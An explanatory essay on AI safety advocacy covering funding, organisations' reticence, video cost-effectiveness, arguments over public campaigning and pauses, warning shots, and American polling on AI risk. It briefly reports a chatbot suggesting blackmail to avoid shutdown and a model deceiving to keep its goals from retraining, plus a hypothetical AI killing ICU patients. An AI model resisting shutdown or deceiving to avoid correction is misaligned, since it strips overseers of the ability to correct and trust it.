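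Funders may have better reasons than taste for limiting advocacy. A useless paper wastes only its budget, while a bad campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a flawed law. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. That weakens the objection, but a bad campaign could still make both problems worse.

Segerie also complains that funders treat repetition as redundancy. A second laboratory that repeats a finding may add little, but an official who hears the same warning from several independent people has more reason to take it seriously. Colleagues have told him that an institution was "already covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023. He argues that a single conversation does little, citing research on deep canvassing in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations.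 This supports repetition only if the effects accumulate. If each conversation does less than the one before, the small effect could be a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

Repetition also makes success harder to measure. If four groups give a minister the same advice and she takes it, none of them can prove that its own work made the difference. Segerie suggests that funders track the total effect instead. By one count, about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. But many of these members might have started talking about AI after ChatGPT even without advocacy, so a funder still can't tell how much its own grants contributed.

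Advocates also have to compete with industry for officials' time. Segerie cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and their associations had 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. He concludes that people in his field don't meet with officials enough. That is probably true, but officials have their own reasons to meet the companies they regulate, so doubling the number of advocates wouldn't necessarily double their meetings.

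### What organisations leave unsaid

Groups that get a hearing may avoid mentioning the danger that worries them most. Segerie says that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely with him obscure it in public. In one case, about ten civil-society groups drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", or limits that AI developers must not cross, but the submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The groups feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, urged the others to name the risks, and eventually sent its own submission. It had also removed the page about risks from its website, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

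Green-Lowe argues that this discretion fails whether or not officials see through it. If they believe a group is an ordinary national-security think tank, they have no special reason to call it in an AI emergency. If they realise it is hiding its main concern, they have no reason to trust it. Segerie is more forgiving and thinks holding back at a first meeting can make sense when the group's proposal is worth adopting for other reasons.

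Segerie searched 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance for particular words, to measure how rarely they mentioned risks such as AI takeover. He found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then pointed out that people can describe a danger without using those words. The reader had the AI model Claude check each submission for its meaning, and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then used an AI model to re-examine 64 submissions about AI pursuing its own goals. He found that about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

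Without the correction, a reader who saw only the count for "takeover" would think that concern about losing control of AI was a hundred times rarer than it was. Segerie interprets the remaining gap between 7% and 0.6% as a sign of self-censorship. But some organisations may fear losing control of AI without expecting extinction, and many of the others probably never held such fears. The joint letter is better evidence of self-censorship, because Segerie knew what the groups behind it thought in private.

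### What a dollar of attention buys

Video is easier to measure than lobbying, since platforms record how long people watch. In 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared what different channels achieve per dollar. Chen founded Manifund, which funds such videos. They calculated quality-adjusted viewer-minutes as

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

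The last three factors are matters of judgement:

- **Qa** is the value of the audience, where 1 is a person chosen at random from the whole world.
- **Qf** is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about a decade.
- **Qm** is how close the message is to the one a funder wants to spread, from −1 for the opposite message to 1 for a perfect match.

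They divided the result by the channel's costs, counting unpaid work at a fair wage and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors. When a channel didn't supply its own figures, they generally assumed the average viewer watched a third of each video.

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as the average person.

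These results are very sensitive to the inputs. Michael Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, objected that the study had underestimated his viewing time. His own figures raised his result from 18 unadjusted minutes per dollar to about 160. The study gave his videos a combined quality weight of about 0.1, which would reduce the 160 to 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, worse than the Super Bowl. He thought the weight should be about 1, which would leave him at 160, as good as some of the best channels. Miles said that the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold, because it overstated his funding and left out videos he made for another channel. Chen replied that the cost estimate was meant to include the value of unpaid time.

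The choice of minutes as the unit also matters. A one-hour video that four million people watch to the end gets more minutes (240 million) than a two-minute video that 100 million people watch (200 million), even though the second reaches 25 times as many people. One reader preferred the second outcome because a good video makes its most important points first. Another ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok clips first.

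Viewer-minutes also don't show whether a video reached new people or the same fans again, whether anyone changed their mind, or what viewers did afterwards. 80,000 Hours, which makes the channel *AI in Context*, estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website.

A channel can also gain minutes by making its message more sensational. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. Chen and Abramovitch's fidelity factor could in principle penalise a misleading title, but they gave each channel a single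 score.

Surveying an audience can be inexpensive. Wilson had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said they had become more concerned. He paid $125.71 in total for 80 of the participants, and the rest were friends and family. But he had no control group, and he asked people to judge their own change of mind immediately after reading an argument for concern. A more convincing test would randomly assign some people to read about something else, then ask everyone the same questions a few weeks later.

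Supporters of online video have nevertheless used cost-effectiveness figures to promote new projects. Mox, a San Francisco venue that planned a paid fellowship for 20 video-makers, advertised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar invested. That figure is an average for established channels and is probably too optimistic for newcomers, many of whom will never find an audience.

### Whether advocacy is still underfunded

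Spending on publicity has grown since the 2025 staff counts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Future of Life Institute has since funded 30 media projects through a programme that it launched in 2025 and plans to fund at $100,000 a month. In February 2026 it also launched a campaign for AI regulation, starting in five states, on which it could spend up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026).

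ControlAI, a British advocacy group, pays established YouTubers to cover AI risk. One such video got 1.6 million views, while everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 combined.

Coefficient Giving's spending on communications is harder to isolate. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* describes a Coefficient Giving programme that funds media and communications as well as meetups, career advice and other projects, and whose grants average about $300,000. Coefficient Giving also gave nearly $2.8 million to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about AI risk and related subjects.

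A rough calculation suggests that publicity still gets a small share of AI safety funding. The funders in Manifund's table expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, though the table counts some of this twice. The Future of Life Institute's campaign, at its full $8 million, and a year of its media programme would cost $9.2 million, or about half a percent of that. The true share must be higher, because this leaves out ControlAI, Coefficient Giving's media grants and many smaller projects, but even ten times as much would be only about 5%.

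These figures leave out advocacy on AI that other philanthropists fund. Humanity AI, a pooled fund whose stated purpose is to make AI serve the public good, announced more than $18 million in grants in May 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for civil-rights advocacy and $500,000 for work that includes promoting public discussion of AI. The industry's political network, Leading the Future, has far more money, and its offshoot Build American AI pays for issue advertising, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports.

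Advocacy therefore still gets little money compared with the rest of AI safety, but we can't tell from viewer-minutes whether the next dollar would do more good in advocacy. The case for more funding differs between kinds of advocacy. Much of the new money pays for reaching voters and viewers, whereas Segerie mainly wants more conversations with the 100 to 1,000 people who have the most influence over AI policy, and with their advisers. He estimates that in France perhaps five people meet policymakers and journalists about these risks.

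## What are the arguments for and against campaigning in public?

People who favour public campaigns generally believe that governments and AI companies won't accept strict limits until voters push them to. Most of their critics within the field want some limits too, but expect a campaign to produce bad rules or to discredit the experts who could have obtained better ones. Others would rather focus on persuading officials, or wait until an AI accident increases support for limits.

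### Pressure from outside

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, made the case for campaigning in public. She argued that insiders depend on the goodwill of companies and officials, who can usually ignore their advice without consequence, and that public pressure gives those companies and officials a reason to listen. Hardly anyone in AI safety was applying public pressure at the time, so she expected one more campaigner to achieve more than one more insider.

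Outside groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities need access from the companies, which can refuse. Elmore suggested that if the public distrusted AI companies enough, the companies might beg for the tests to clear their names. She was drawing on animal welfare advocacy, where she used to work. The Humane League persuades food companies to promise better conditions for animals, but it also holds protests. A company that refuses may also attract more radical activists, who break into farms at night to film.

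A food company can keep such a promise and stay in business, but an AI company that stopped training new models would soon fall behind its competitors. Public pressure is therefore more likely to persuade AI companies to give testers access than to persuade them to pause voluntarily. Elmore wants governments to impose the pause on every company worldwide.

She had already defended "Pause AI" as a slogan that keeps its meaning when simplified. She also thinks it would do little harm even if lawmakers understood nothing else. "Regulate AI" could lead to almost any law, but a clumsy law inspired by "Pause AI" would probably still slow the companies down. US government agencies take 3.4 years on average to finish an environmental assessment of a large project. A delay like that would be extremely valuable to someone who expects dangerous AI within five years. Someone who thinks catastrophe is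 unlikely and expects AI to cure diseases would consider it mostly harmful.

Elmore admits that a pause could itself be dangerous. Governments might limit the computing power that companies may use while researchers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware. If those methods became twice as efficient every year, a company that resumed training after four years could make a sixteenfold jump at once, without the intermediate models on which people might have tested safety methods. She suggests that regulators raise the limit gradually, on a schedule.

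She also worries that a politician could ruin the slogan. If Donald Trump called for a pause, his opponents might start to defend AI. But she expects AI to become a partisan issue whether or not safety groups campaign, and thinks a diverse coalition is the best protection.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI began campaigning because it had lost hope in its own research. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, since they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed".

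In 2023, OpenAI's newest models were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made them more pessimistic about the time left. The public was also more receptive than they had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. Later that year, Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

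MIRI now argues that researchers won't solve alignment in time, so only an international halt can prevent extinction. It thinks governments will agree to a halt only if they understand why they need one, and that ordinary political bargaining would reduce such a law to a compromise. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* therefore commits it to saying bluntly that it expects misaligned superhuman AI to kill everyone. Many other organisations already offer a milder message, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. MIRI accepts that some people may stop inviting it to meetings.

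Despite this bluntness, MIRI still follows much of the inside-game strategy. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, and it wants to reach the public largely because elected officials try to please voters. It doesn't organise protests. It also asks, more modestly, that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, chip controls and procedures they would need to halt AI development if they later decided to.

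Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She expected more from technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader thought MIRI had given up on research too soon, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to devise an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Similarly, physicists spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search.

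Another reader warned that if alignment appeared to make progress over the next few years, people might stop believing MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress was illusory. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but admitted that without this assumption they would be much less keen on government intervention. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about MIRI's strategy if they differ on what research could achieve in the time left.

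### Who is still open to persuasion

In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argues for appealing to the public because almost everyone else has already taken sides. He cites research that found persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject. A failed attempt leaves them knowing more, which makes the next attempt harder. He thought this had already happened by early 2025 to AI researchers, American officials and people who argued about AI online.

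Most other people had no settled opinion. Many imagined that programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line, and Ruthenis found that they tended to react appropriately when they learned that nobody fully understands how the systems work. If enough of them became aware of the danger, politicians would have a reason to act. He therefore worried about bad first impressions, and thought PauseAI had started protesting too early, since people who first heard about AI risk from a handful of demonstrators might dismiss it for good.

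His claim about experts is too strong. A commenter objected that AI researchers revise their views all the time as the technology changes. Officials who know the subject well can change their minds too. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in 2024. A year later he supported its milder successor, SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's first reasoning model had made him expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics or coding soon, and that he and the bill's supporters had come to understand each other better.

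The public may also be harder to persuade than Ruthenis hopes. Another commenter described office workers whose bosses buy them AI tools that don't work and then raise their targets. These workers' resentment of AI is useful to campaigners, but campaigners who tell them that AI is improving fast will sound like their bosses.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would damage the support that AI safety already has. His first reason is that nobody knows which policies will work for long. A pause at the level of GPT-4, or a rule for all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, would have been basically unworkable by 2025. Experts can change their proposals, but people who have marched for a demand may see any change as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat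 belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas a fall in the risk of extinction cannot be seen.

A simple demand to halt AI largely avoids this problem. Leicht observes that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united very different people behind one policy. PauseAI and MIRI have a goal as ambitious as that, though Leicht says AI safety has none. His objection therefore applies mostly to campaigners who want detailed regulation. Campaigners for a halt can keep asking for the same thing for years, though they would find it hard to change course if the halt turned out to be a mistake.

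Leicht also doubts that fear of losing control of AI could hold a movement together. To grow, the movement would have to recruit people who care more about jobs, inequality or the environment, and those causes could take over. Politicians might then satisfy the demand for regulation with popular rules that do nothing to prevent catastrophe. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* raises the same worry and adds that rules adopted for other reasons could make it harder to pass rules that would prevent extinction.

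American politics in 2026 looks much as Leicht predicted. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) observed in April that people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to know a lot about it, and the data-centre votes in November were largely about bills and water. But the safety field can hardly have caused this, since almost no major AI safety organisation had worked on coalition-building or activism, according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026). Staying out of public campaigning did not keep the issue confined to experts, so groups that stay out now may only be letting others direct the public's anger.

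Leicht worries more about astroturfing, which means presenting organised support as if it were spontaneous. Ninety-nine senators voted in 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks public opposition influenced politicians because they believed it was genuine. Senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing groups with links to the major funders. If they learned that the same funders had built a movement, they might dismiss all public concern about AI.

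Some organisers reply that a vote counts the same whoever inspired it. Leicht answers that politicians treat a few thousand activists as a sign of what many more voters think. Suppose a senator gets 5,000 calls about AI, and assumes that each spontaneous caller represents 100 voters and each recruited caller represents five. If she thinks 90% of the calls are spontaneous, she will infer that about 450,000 voters are concerned. If news of a funded campaign lowers her estimate to 20%, she will infer only 120,000 from the same calls. The organisers would then need to generate almost four times as many calls to bring her back to the first figure. The numbers are invented, but they show that organising can still help if it adds enough callers, and that it is most likely to backfire where many people were already calling unprompted.

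Leicht's final worry is that public campaigning could undermine expert advice, because few outsiders can tell a careful think tank from a protest group, and opponents will blame each for the other's mistakes. In 2026 Transformer reported that a young man linked to an attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI had to issue a statement condemning the violence. Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but only when people see the two as clearly separate, which is unlikely if they share funders.

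Much of this case depends on whether existing support is strong enough to use. Leicht thinks it is, and that movement-building would waste it. But his best example is a vote to block something, and passing strict limits against the industry's opposition would take more sustained pressure. Very few people based their vote on AI in the 2026 midterms. Existing support has also produced few activists. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* counted little more than 1,000 people who had pledged to join a march on Washington.

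In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits repeated quiet meetings between Rishi Sunak and prominent safety advocates with the British AI safety institute and the first international AI safety summit, but thinks the time for this approach has mostly passed. He would prefer a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Artists could campaign on copyright in the same way, and unions on jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly calls for mobilising at least some groups of the public, rather than everyone.

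Narrow groups are harder for another cause to capture, and a scandal in one doesn't necessarily hurt the rest. But a copyright law does little about an AI system that nobody can control. Leicht's alternative reduces catastrophic risk only if these groups also support broader safety laws later.

### Bad rules that last

Dean Ball instead objects that public pressure could lead to laws before anyone knows what they should require. "Regulation invites path dependency", he told 80,000 Hours, meaning that early rules shape what follows and are hard to undo. His example is an AI system that can learn new skills on the job. It might do this by keeping a very large amount of text in its working memory, and the rules for today's models would then need little change. Or it might permanently alter itself as it learns, and the system in use would no longer be the one that inspectors tested. A law written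 now could be designed for the wrong kind of system.

Ball developed this argument in a debate with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025). Tegmark wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that would make companies convince independent experts that a powerful system was safe before releasing it. Ball replied that the FDA shows how rules stay in place after the assumptions behind them are abandoned. Its trials measure average results in large groups of patients, which made sense when scientists thought a disease was much the same in everyone. Scientists now know that cancer differs from person to person and may need personalised treatment, but too many interests depend on the existing trials for the system to change easily.

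He also expected an AI regulator to end up serving other concerns. He would not worry about the result if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether a new model would take over the world, but he thought a board with union representatives might block a useful model to protect jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system would not overthrow the US government.

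Tegmark also defended vague public demands. He argued that Americans first agreed that child pornography should be illegal, and experts then worked out the legal definitions. Similarly, a broad statement against superintelligence could create the political will for experts to draft a careful law. This is a good answer to the complaint that campaigners have no detailed policy, but it doesn't resolve Ball's worry about who else would influence the drafting.

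The two men's estimates of the danger were very far apart. Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could go on to release superintelligence without meeting any safety standards. A simple condition shows how much this matters. An early law is worth having if

p × r > L

where p is the probability of catastrophe without it, r is the share of that risk the law removes, and L is the harm from locking in a bad rule, as a fraction of the harm from the catastrophe. If the law would halve the risk, Tegmark should accept it as long as L is below 45%. Ball should accept it only if L is below 0.005%. They could agree completely about how badly regulators behave and still reach opposite conclusions.

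The dispute is also partly about trust in government, because Ball thinks early regulation could make AI less safe, for example by giving a small approved group a monopoly on superintelligence. In that case r would be negative, and the law would not be justified however high the estimate of p.

Ball's preference for waiting also depends on the danger becoming visible while there is still time to act. He changed his mind and supported SB 53 in 2025, after superhuman mathematics began to look close, and said that reasoning models could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis without any new design. In November 2026, AI helped prove it. By that standard, the case for waiting is now weaker, although he could still say that nobody knows how future systems will learn.

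### Persuading the people who decide

Segerie of CeSIA agrees with the campaigners that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, but would put more effort into the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and the people around them. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he argues that useful safety measures already exist but companies aren't applying them. Anthropic got the highest score in SaferAI's ratings of risk management, 35%, while a company that adopted the best practices of all its competitors would score 59%.

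A reader doubted that today's best practices would be enough for future models, and 59% is far from a full score. Segerie answered that outside testing and incident reports would also show when existing methods were starting to fail. He cited estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to 19%. These are one person's guesses, but even by his revised estimate, the agreement would cut the risk by more than half.

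Segerie tracks a policymaker's progress through a belief funnel with four levels:

- **Level 0:** She knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** She is convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- **Level 2:** She actively pushes for measures to reduce it.
- **Level 3:** She keeps pushing even when it costs her something or leaves her isolated.

He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached Level 0. He counts about three members of Congress at Level 3. One reader proposed an eight-step scale that separates private concern from public statements, and a first action from regular effort. Those distinctions would make progress easier to measure, since anyone can check a speech or a vote.

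Segerie treats voter pressure as a mostly separate funnel. It changes what an official stands to gain or lose by acting, while the belief funnel changes what she thinks she ought to do. A minister who fears voters may pass an AI law and then neglect to enforce it once they lose interest, whereas an adviser who believes in the danger will notice a loophole in the draft and keep asking about enforcement after public attention fades. But a convinced adviser can achieve little if her minister doesn't expect the issue to win votes. Segerie expects European regulators to be timid with the EU's AI Act unless political concern grows, as he says they have been with its social media law.

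He doesn't think advocates can save time by going directly to top leaders. A president's views are roughly the average of his advisers', and a law depends on the people who draft it, enforce it and explain it to the public.

The plan rests on Segerie's belief that most of these people have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Ball has suggested that many have heard about human-level AI and dismissed it, because in international policy circles the idea sounds like an American imperialist project. Segerie thinks this calls for advocates independent of American companies. But if Ball is right, many meetings will take more work than Segerie's funnel implies, because the official will have already dismissed the idea.

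Segerie also concedes that an organisation with a reputation for advocacy can lose its invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. Like Elmore, he thinks some groups should speak from inside and others from outside. This works only if officials can tell the two kinds of group apart, which Leicht doubts.

### Waiting for a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that might cause governments to act. Governments imposed strict rules on airlines after a series of crashes, and tightened the rules for nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island. Some people in AI safety therefore expect an accident to win more support than years of campaigning.

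In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) finds it callous to hope for a disaster and doesn't expect one to help people who haven't prepared for it. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already believed that such an event would prove AI dangerous, they can recognise it quickly, and it suggests what to do next.

She imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. Reports would come from one hospital at a time, and the first might blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Some might even debate whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

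Elmore's main real example is an experiment at Anthropic in which a model behaved deceptively to protect its existing goals from further training. She says safety researchers had long agreed that such a discovery would be a reason to stop, but when it came, they argued about whether it counted. They had some reason to argue, since, as a commenter on Ruthenis's essay pointed out, the model had preserved its goals only weakly and the experimenters had designed the prompts carefully to produce the effect. Segerie wants safety researchers to publish predictions in advance, so that it is at least harder to dispute later what they expected.

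AI accidents may also be harder to learn from. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI with aviation, where investigators study every crash exhaustively, and with the Apollo programme, whose engineers identified the exact cause of a fatal fire. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may never be a warning shot that brings an adequate response.

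Several of Elmore's readers preferred to think about windows of opportunity, which need not be disasters. Political scientists have studied how sudden events put an issue on the agenda, and ChatGPT's release set off a flurry of policymaking, although little of it lasted. One reader argued that if change comes in bursts, advocates should keep draft laws ready, build relationships and save some of their credibility for the right moment. Elmore agreed, but insisted that somebody still has to persuade people first, which is slow work. These aims can conflict for a single group, because warning loudly now may leave it with less credibility when a window opens, while staying quiet means fewer people will understand the event when it comes.

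Segerie thinks that Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company's later meeting with the White House, may have done more in 2026 to make politicians aware of cyber risks than every civil-society group combined. An American executive order followed, but he says it nearly failed and doesn't cover biological risks or loss of control. The ministerial advisers he met accepted only the danger of hacking, which they already understood, and some asked whether it was all just hype. CeSIA tried to use the moment to explain the other risks, but Segerie admits it was too slow.

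## What does the public already think about AI risk?

Most Americans already worry about AI, think it is developing too fast, and want the government to make companies build it safely, but few rank it among the most important problems. Pollsters keep finding both, though the figures depend heavily on the question's wording and the answer options.

### How worried people are

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys because he distrusted any single one. He used only surveys in which researchers picked people at random, by telephone number or address. Many polls on AI instead use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and these can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

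In all five surveys, more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one. Four of them, all from 2026, were:

| Pollster | Adults surveyed | Question, in brief | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Does growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% | 34% |
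| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | Will AI's effect on the country over ten years be negative or positive? | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Is AI bad or good for society? | 57% | 42% |

In the fifth, which Gallup ran in May with 3,270 adults, 9% took the positive view.

The positive share varies so much largely because polls handle middle answers differently. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, had almost everyone choose between good and bad. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes another Ipsos survey, which let people call AI's effect on society mixed. Most did, and only 10% called it positive. Someone could therefore use Ipsos figures to argue either that Americans like AI or that they hate it.

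Pew offers the best view of the trend because it has asked its question every year since 2021. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who are more concerned than excited about AI rises from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stays within two points of that. Nearly all of the rise came in one year, when ChatGPT was spreading and the open letters on pausing AI and on extinction appeared. These figures don't show how much of it was due to the warnings and how much to ChatGPT itself. The share hasn't risen after three more years of publicity, although it might have fallen without that publicity.

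Opinion about the speed of AI development looks just as steady. The AP-NORC Center surveyed a random sample of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, Pew Research Center had found 63% and 2% with a question that also allowed "not sure" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

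In September, Quinnipiac asked about the danger that most concerns the AI safety field: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the widely quoted total of 73%. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

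That total, three-quarters of Americans, can include people who are somewhat concerned about a catastrophe but think it very unlikely. Stronger wording produces much lower figures. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents in the October Ipsos poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. When the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Roughly three in ten Americans, then, think extinction is a serious prospect, which is still a large share for an idea that researchers once feared would make them look ridiculous.

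However, people worry more about other risks. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers worried respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Americans are also more pessimistic about AI than much of the world. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. American polls are therefore a poor guide to how people in Indonesia, for example, would respond to a campaign for an international agreement.

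### A pause, a ban or safety rules

Pollsters first asked about pausing AI development in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month halt to training more powerful systems. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on how it described the proposal. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, repeated the poll with somewhat more neutral wording and found 51% in favour.

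Later polls have mostly asked about stopping development until AI is safe, which could take far longer than six months. One came from the Future of Life Institute (2025) itself. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that runs its own polls, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel on June 10 and 11 and made them choose between pairs of policies. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the issue, offered four options for the pace of development.

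| Poll | What people were choosing | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | A six-month pause | 58–61% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | The same, in more neutral wording | 51% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% |
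| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Stopping powerful AI until people can evaluate its safety, or one of three other options | 30% |

In a single poll, support for the same ban was either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. The 42-point difference is ten times the poll's margin of error, which only accounts for chance in who answered. The institute concludes that many voters chose the ban over no rules at all because they disliked having no rules. It found a smaller shift of the same kind over local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

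The other advocacy poll and Quinnipiac's differ for a similar reason. Just under two-thirds supported a pause when the Future of Life Institute asked them about it, but only 30% picked stopping from Quinnipiac's list, where 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Both sets of figures can be right, because the first measures how many people would accept a government-imposed pause and the second how many would ask for one if they had a choice. A group such as PauseAI can therefore count on far fewer committed supporters than the poll most favorable to it implies.

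The wording of poll questions has changed too much since 2023 to tell whether support for a pause has grown. The institute's 2025 figure is close to the 2023 results even though the later question was about a much longer halt, so support may have hardened somewhat.

A sponsor with a stake in the issue does not always get the more alarming result. In September 2025, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used dangerously, and gave weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. The question was leading, yet only 63% said yes in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a smaller share than told Quinnipiac a year later that they were concerned about human survival. Demand Progress let people answer "unsure", and 20% did, whereas Quinnipiac's scale had an option that suited people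 who were only slightly worried.

People agree most readily with a statement that mentions no downside. The AI Policy Institute's highest figure, 86%, was for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, which few people would oppose when asked only to agree or disagree. When the institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The lower end of that range is probably a better guide to how a real bill would fare, and it is still a clear majority.

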